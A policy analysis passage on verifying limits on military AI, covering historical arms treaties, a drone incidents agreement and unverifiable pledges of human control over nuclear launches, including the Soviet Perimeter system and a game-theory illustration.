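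Fujimoto and Benz hope that limits on computing power will be more useful for military AI than for AI in general, and they propose research to find out. Their hope is plausible for the large systems that help plan campaigns, but much less so for a drone that only needs to recognise a truck.

### What the treaties show

Some agreements have worked without inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers. Each government checked the other with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

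A similar proposal had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for weapons and spaceflight, but by the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. This second explanation offers less hope of checking limits on drones, because better sensors won't help if there is no visible difference to detect.

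The INF Treaty needed inspectors. American negotiators first asked for access to any missile site at any time, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The two sides settled for much narrower access. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure the neutrons from their warheads.

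Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a breach by itself. The United States made its accusation public only in 2014. Russia denied it, and the United States eventually withdrew from the treaty. Sceptics at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complain that Washington is usually slow to confront violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and the years of delay in this case support them.

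The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the secret Soviet programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty. This is the most worrying precedent for Scharre because in biotechnology, as in drone software, the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden work.

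Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could check the other's compliance through satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, and it expired in February 2026. Washington knew at once that Russia was refusing inspections, but this didn't enable it to save the treaty.

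### How visible would a breach be?

Scharre's measures differ greatly in how hard they would be to verify. The times below are rough estimates. They exclude the nuclear pledge because outsiders cannot observe nuclear command systems.

| Measure | What a breach would look like | Who could see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-judgement rule | A commander approves an attack without enough information, or sets limits so wide that they mean little | The army's own officers; outsiders only through leaks, captured records or a trial | Months or years, if ever |
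| Antipersonnel ban | Autonomous drones attack people | The victims see the attack, but need captured drones or a pattern of strikes to show that no pilot chose the target | Suspicion within days, good evidence after weeks or months |
| Testing measure | A government stops publishing its methods, or publishes them and ignores them | Anyone can see what it publishes; only its own military sees the tests | At once if it stops publishing; otherwise perhaps after an accident |
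| Incidents agreement | A drone comes dangerously close, ignores a signal or opens fire | The crew or operators on the other side, who can record it | At once |

Compliance with the human-judgement rule is the hardest to check. An army that keeps good records could prove its compliance to its own courts, but it would be unlikely to give those records to an enemy. The antipersonnel ban is in between. Victims of violations have strong reasons to collect evidence, and if autonomous attacks become common, somebody will probably capture a drone that still has its software. But a few hundred autonomous attacks among many thousands by piloted drones could easily go unnoticed.

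The testing measure needs little monitoring, because a government that only pretended to test its weapons would gain almost nothing and would risk fielding weapons that fail its own troops.

### The agreement on incidents at sea

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Neither government wanted a war to start this way, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

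The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions with an agreed code. They could watch the other side's ships but had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over its ships. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or what they carried. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so a good deal was left to the captains' judgment. When something went wrong, each navy complained through the other's attaché, and officers from both met every year to review the incidents.

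Compliance was easy to check because the ship in danger was also the witness, so nobody had to inspect anything or reveal a secret. The same would be true of drones. The Pentagon published video from the drone's camera just two days after the Reaper crash of 2023. Such evidence would be just as useful whether a person or a program was flying.

Countries have not always behaved well when others could see what they were doing. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters. In 2014 the United States and China agreed on non-binding rules similar to those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of its aircraft between 2021 and 2023. The 1972 agreement worked better mainly because both navies wanted fewer accidents, whereas China may see some advantage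 in making American patrols uncomfortable.

The rules would need some additions to cover drones. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that armed autonomous craft could follow rules for signalling clearly before they escalate, much as a warship might fire a warning shot. Navies would also need a way to deal with faults, because a bad update could make every drone in a fleet misbehave at once. In the 1970s an admiral could ask a captain why he had turned towards another ship, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that the failures of AI systems are often hard to explain. A navy that can't explain why its drone turned will have trouble convincing anyone that it was an accident.

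## Human control of nuclear weapons: a pledge that cannot be verified

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to order, carry out or withhold a nuclear launch. Governments keep the details secret because an enemy who understood them could try to disable the system. Scharre's proposed pledge of strict human control over nuclear weapons would therefore have to work without reliable verification.

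### Where AI could enter

AI could play a part at several stages, and the pledge clearly covers only the launch.

| Stage | What AI could do | Does the pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar data to detect a missile launch | Only if governments read "human control" broadly |
| Intelligence analysis | Look for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack | Only if governments read "human control" broadly |
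| Planning | Propose targets and responses to a leader | Unclear if the leader simply accepts what the program proposes |
| Launch | Order or carry out a nuclear strike | Yes |

Few people want to keep AI out of the earlier stages altogether. NSCAI, the US commission that opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2021, thought that AI should help with early warning, where comparing several sensors could expose a false alarm. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI "integral" to his command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Even so, nuclear operations were not the Pentagon's priority. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that June that they were "taking a back seat" to uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, although some work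 went on, for example to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. (Michael Depp worked with Scharre at the Center for a New American Security.)

Nuclear-armed drones do not fit neatly into the table. Launching a missile is a decision to strike, because a missile cannot patrol and return. But an uncrewed bomber or submarine could carry a warhead before anyone had decided to use it, relying on its software and a radio link. Russia is developing an underwater drone of this sort, the Poseidon. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) urged the United States to rule out putting nuclear weapons on any drone that can return.

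### The Soviet "dead hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system that automated part of the decision to retaliate. It is known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Depp and Scharre and to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, it reportedly works like this:

1. Somebody switches the system on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
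3. If they detect one, the system checks for a link to the leadership and waits a set time for a signal.
4. If no signal comes, the system treats the leaders as dead and gives a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.
5. The officer decides whether to fire.

Soviet leaders feared a first strike that would kill everyone authorized to order retaliation. With Perimeter, the attacker would still face retaliation after such a strike. The system could also make a crisis calmer. A leader who has a few minutes to judge an ambiguous warning may feel he must fire before he is killed. If he knows that retaliation will follow his death, he can wait.

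The system creates a new way for a war to start by accident. If the sensors registered another disaster as a nuclear explosion while communications were down, a junior officer would be free to launch and would have good reason to think that war had already begun. Russian officials described the system as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

Under the pledge, Russia could also keep Perimeter and still claim that humans control its weapons, because a person makes the final decision. Depp and Scharre think American policy already rules out a similar system, but they want the United States to say so explicitly because some American analysts have called for one.

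### What governments have promised

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain promised the same year that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". France joined both countries in a statement on maintaining human control.

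The British wording would exclude a junior officer in a bunker, who is not a political leader. The American wording is broader in another respect, because "informing" a decision could include early warning and analysis. Depp and Scharre ask what this would mean in practice. For instance, an officer might give the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack without having examined the data behind it. The policy does not settle whether that officer counts as the human in the loop.

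China called at the UN in 2021 for human control of "relevant weapon systems", according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step but describe overall progress since early 2024 as modest.

Schwartz and Horowitz list policy commitments from China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list omits Russia, the only other permanent member of the Security Council, as well as India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of the commitments is a treaty. In November 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* noted that governments had found it easy to disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons but had made no formal commitments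 to renounce one.

That month Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for managing those risks. AI was not among the main points reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

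### Why an unverifiable pledge might still work

NSCAI recommended in 2021 that the United States declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. It conceded that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still be stabilising. A country confident that its rivals are not building risky automated systems has less reason to build its own.

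The commission called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but it assumed that each side would prefer to hold back if the other did, which game theorists call an assurance game. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever its rival does, so confidence that the rival will hold back gives it no reason to do the same.

Here is an illustration, with invented numbers for what one state gets in each case.

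| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps human control** | 4 | 0 |
| **State automates** | 3 | 2 |

Automating against a restrained rival earns 3 instead of 4 because it adds a risk of accidental war. Restraint against an automated rival earns 0 because the state fears that it could not respond in time. Let *p* be the state's confidence that its rival will keep human control. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good when

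4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

So a state needs at least two-thirds confidence, not proof, and a pledge would be useful if it raised a doubtful state's confidence to that level.

But a state planning to automate would make the same promise. Its payoff is 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival automates too, so it wants to reassure its rival. Suppose a state is 60% confident that its rival will hold back. If the rival would sign the pledge whatever its plans, the state's confidence stays at 60% after the rival signs.

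A pledge is better evidence of a rival's intentions when liars are reluctant to make it. Suppose every honest rival would sign, but only 70% of those planning to automate would, because the others feared exposure or trouble at home. Starting from 60% confidence that a rival is honest, a signature would raise that confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 68%, just enough for restraint. This is the best argument for putting the promise into domestic law, as *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recommends. Schwartz and Horowitz expect verification to be extremely hard, if not impossible, but spies and intercepted messages might still reveal a secret programme. A public commitment would make that discovery more damaging.

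A promise can also affect the government that makes it, because official policy limits what its officers and weapons designers may build, whether or not other countries believe it. Depp and Scharre favour a law because policy is easy to reverse. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to deny funds to any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

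### Reasons to automate that a pledge does not touch

Perimeter is the only real case of a dead hand in this literature, and it does not fit the assurance game well. The Soviet Union built it because it feared that American missiles would kill its leaders, not because it was copying an American system. An American promise of human control would not have reduced that threat, since the missiles would have been just as fast and accurate.

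Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend that nuclear powers make sure enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. In the game, this would make restraint less dangerous against an automated rival. If restraint against such a rival were worth 1 instead of 0, a state would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would also show restraint. If it were worth 2, the state would lose nothing by restraint and would not need the pledge. But new missiles and submarines meant to survive an attack can look threatening to the other side, which may then fear for its own leaders.

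NSCAI noted another motive in a footnote. Leaders may trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. The commission doubted that a political agreement could do much about this.

Schwartz and Horowitz add a more aggressive motive, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. If a computer will launch automatically, the enemy can no longer count on the leader who made the threat to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

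Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea, on 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin first vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if it did. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would fire automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Each member of the public saw one version, and the MPs saw both in random order.

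In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. The second survey dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

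The results for MPs were weaker.

| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental Russian launch | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, but they were about nine points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer. Making the nuclear threat explicit caused most of the change, and automation added a little more.

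Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving that its system was on, because it would not show its enemies the code. It would also be tempted to bluff. So the study gives some reason to think automation could help a blackmailer, but no reason to think the advantage would outweigh the danger of an accident.

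In the game, such an advantage would raise the payoff from automating against a restrained rival. If that payoff rose from 3 to 3.5, a state would need to be 80% confident that its rival would show restraint before doing the same became the better choice. If it rose above 4, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no level of confidence would make restraint the better choice.

This kind of breach would at least become known, since a secret machine can't frighten anyone. But a dead hand built for defence can reassure a country's own leaders even if the enemy has never heard of it, so a government could sign the pledge and keep the system secret.

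### When the human is misinformed

A person can make the decision and still be acting on a machine's mistake. CNN reported an episode of this kind in September 2026, though it did not involve nuclear command. During the war with Iran that spring, an American intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). US forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air before anyone found the error.

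*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that one of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and the whole account comes from four anonymous sources. It is also unclear how the analyst used the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad analysts, but that AI made it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where their data came from.

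A rule requiring human decisions would not have prevented the episode, because people wrote the report, believed it and sent the planes. People also stopped the operation in time.

The Cold War offers examples on both sides. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated it as a malfunction. The system showed suspiciously few missiles, and radar, which provided independent evidence, had not picked them up. In the same period the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions, so its estimates reflected Soviet officials' own fears. Schwartz and Horowitz report that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

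### From a promise to safeguards

Several proposals are meant to give people in Petrov's position a better chance of spotting an error. The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. Depp and Scharre suggest considering a similar rule for AI, with two systems that use different algorithms and training data. This would help against a fault in one system, but less so if both were wrong for the same reason, which is a real possibility when there is almost no data from nuclear wars to train on.

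They also ask how a program should word its findings. If it detects a missile being fueled, it could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Preparing to launch" is a guess about intentions, and an analyst who reads it may not think to look for another explanation.

By 2026 the proposals had turned to agreements between governments. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, complained that nuclear powers had no agreed definition of a human in the loop and no way to hold anyone to it. He called for a formal, ideally binding, commitment and for technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wanted nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation so that leaders would have more time to question a warning.

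American and Chinese experts made a separate set of proposals in September, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, they included putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The worry was that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the other government might have only minutes to work out whether anyone had ordered the interference.

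Rivals could see some of these measures, such as a hotline or a law, but they couldn't check whether a firebreak or a second algorithm was in place. That matters less than it would for a limit on drones, because a safeguard against false alarms benefits the government that adopts it even if its rival does nothing. That government has little reason to cheat unless it comes to believe that a faster response is worth the risk of a mistaken one.
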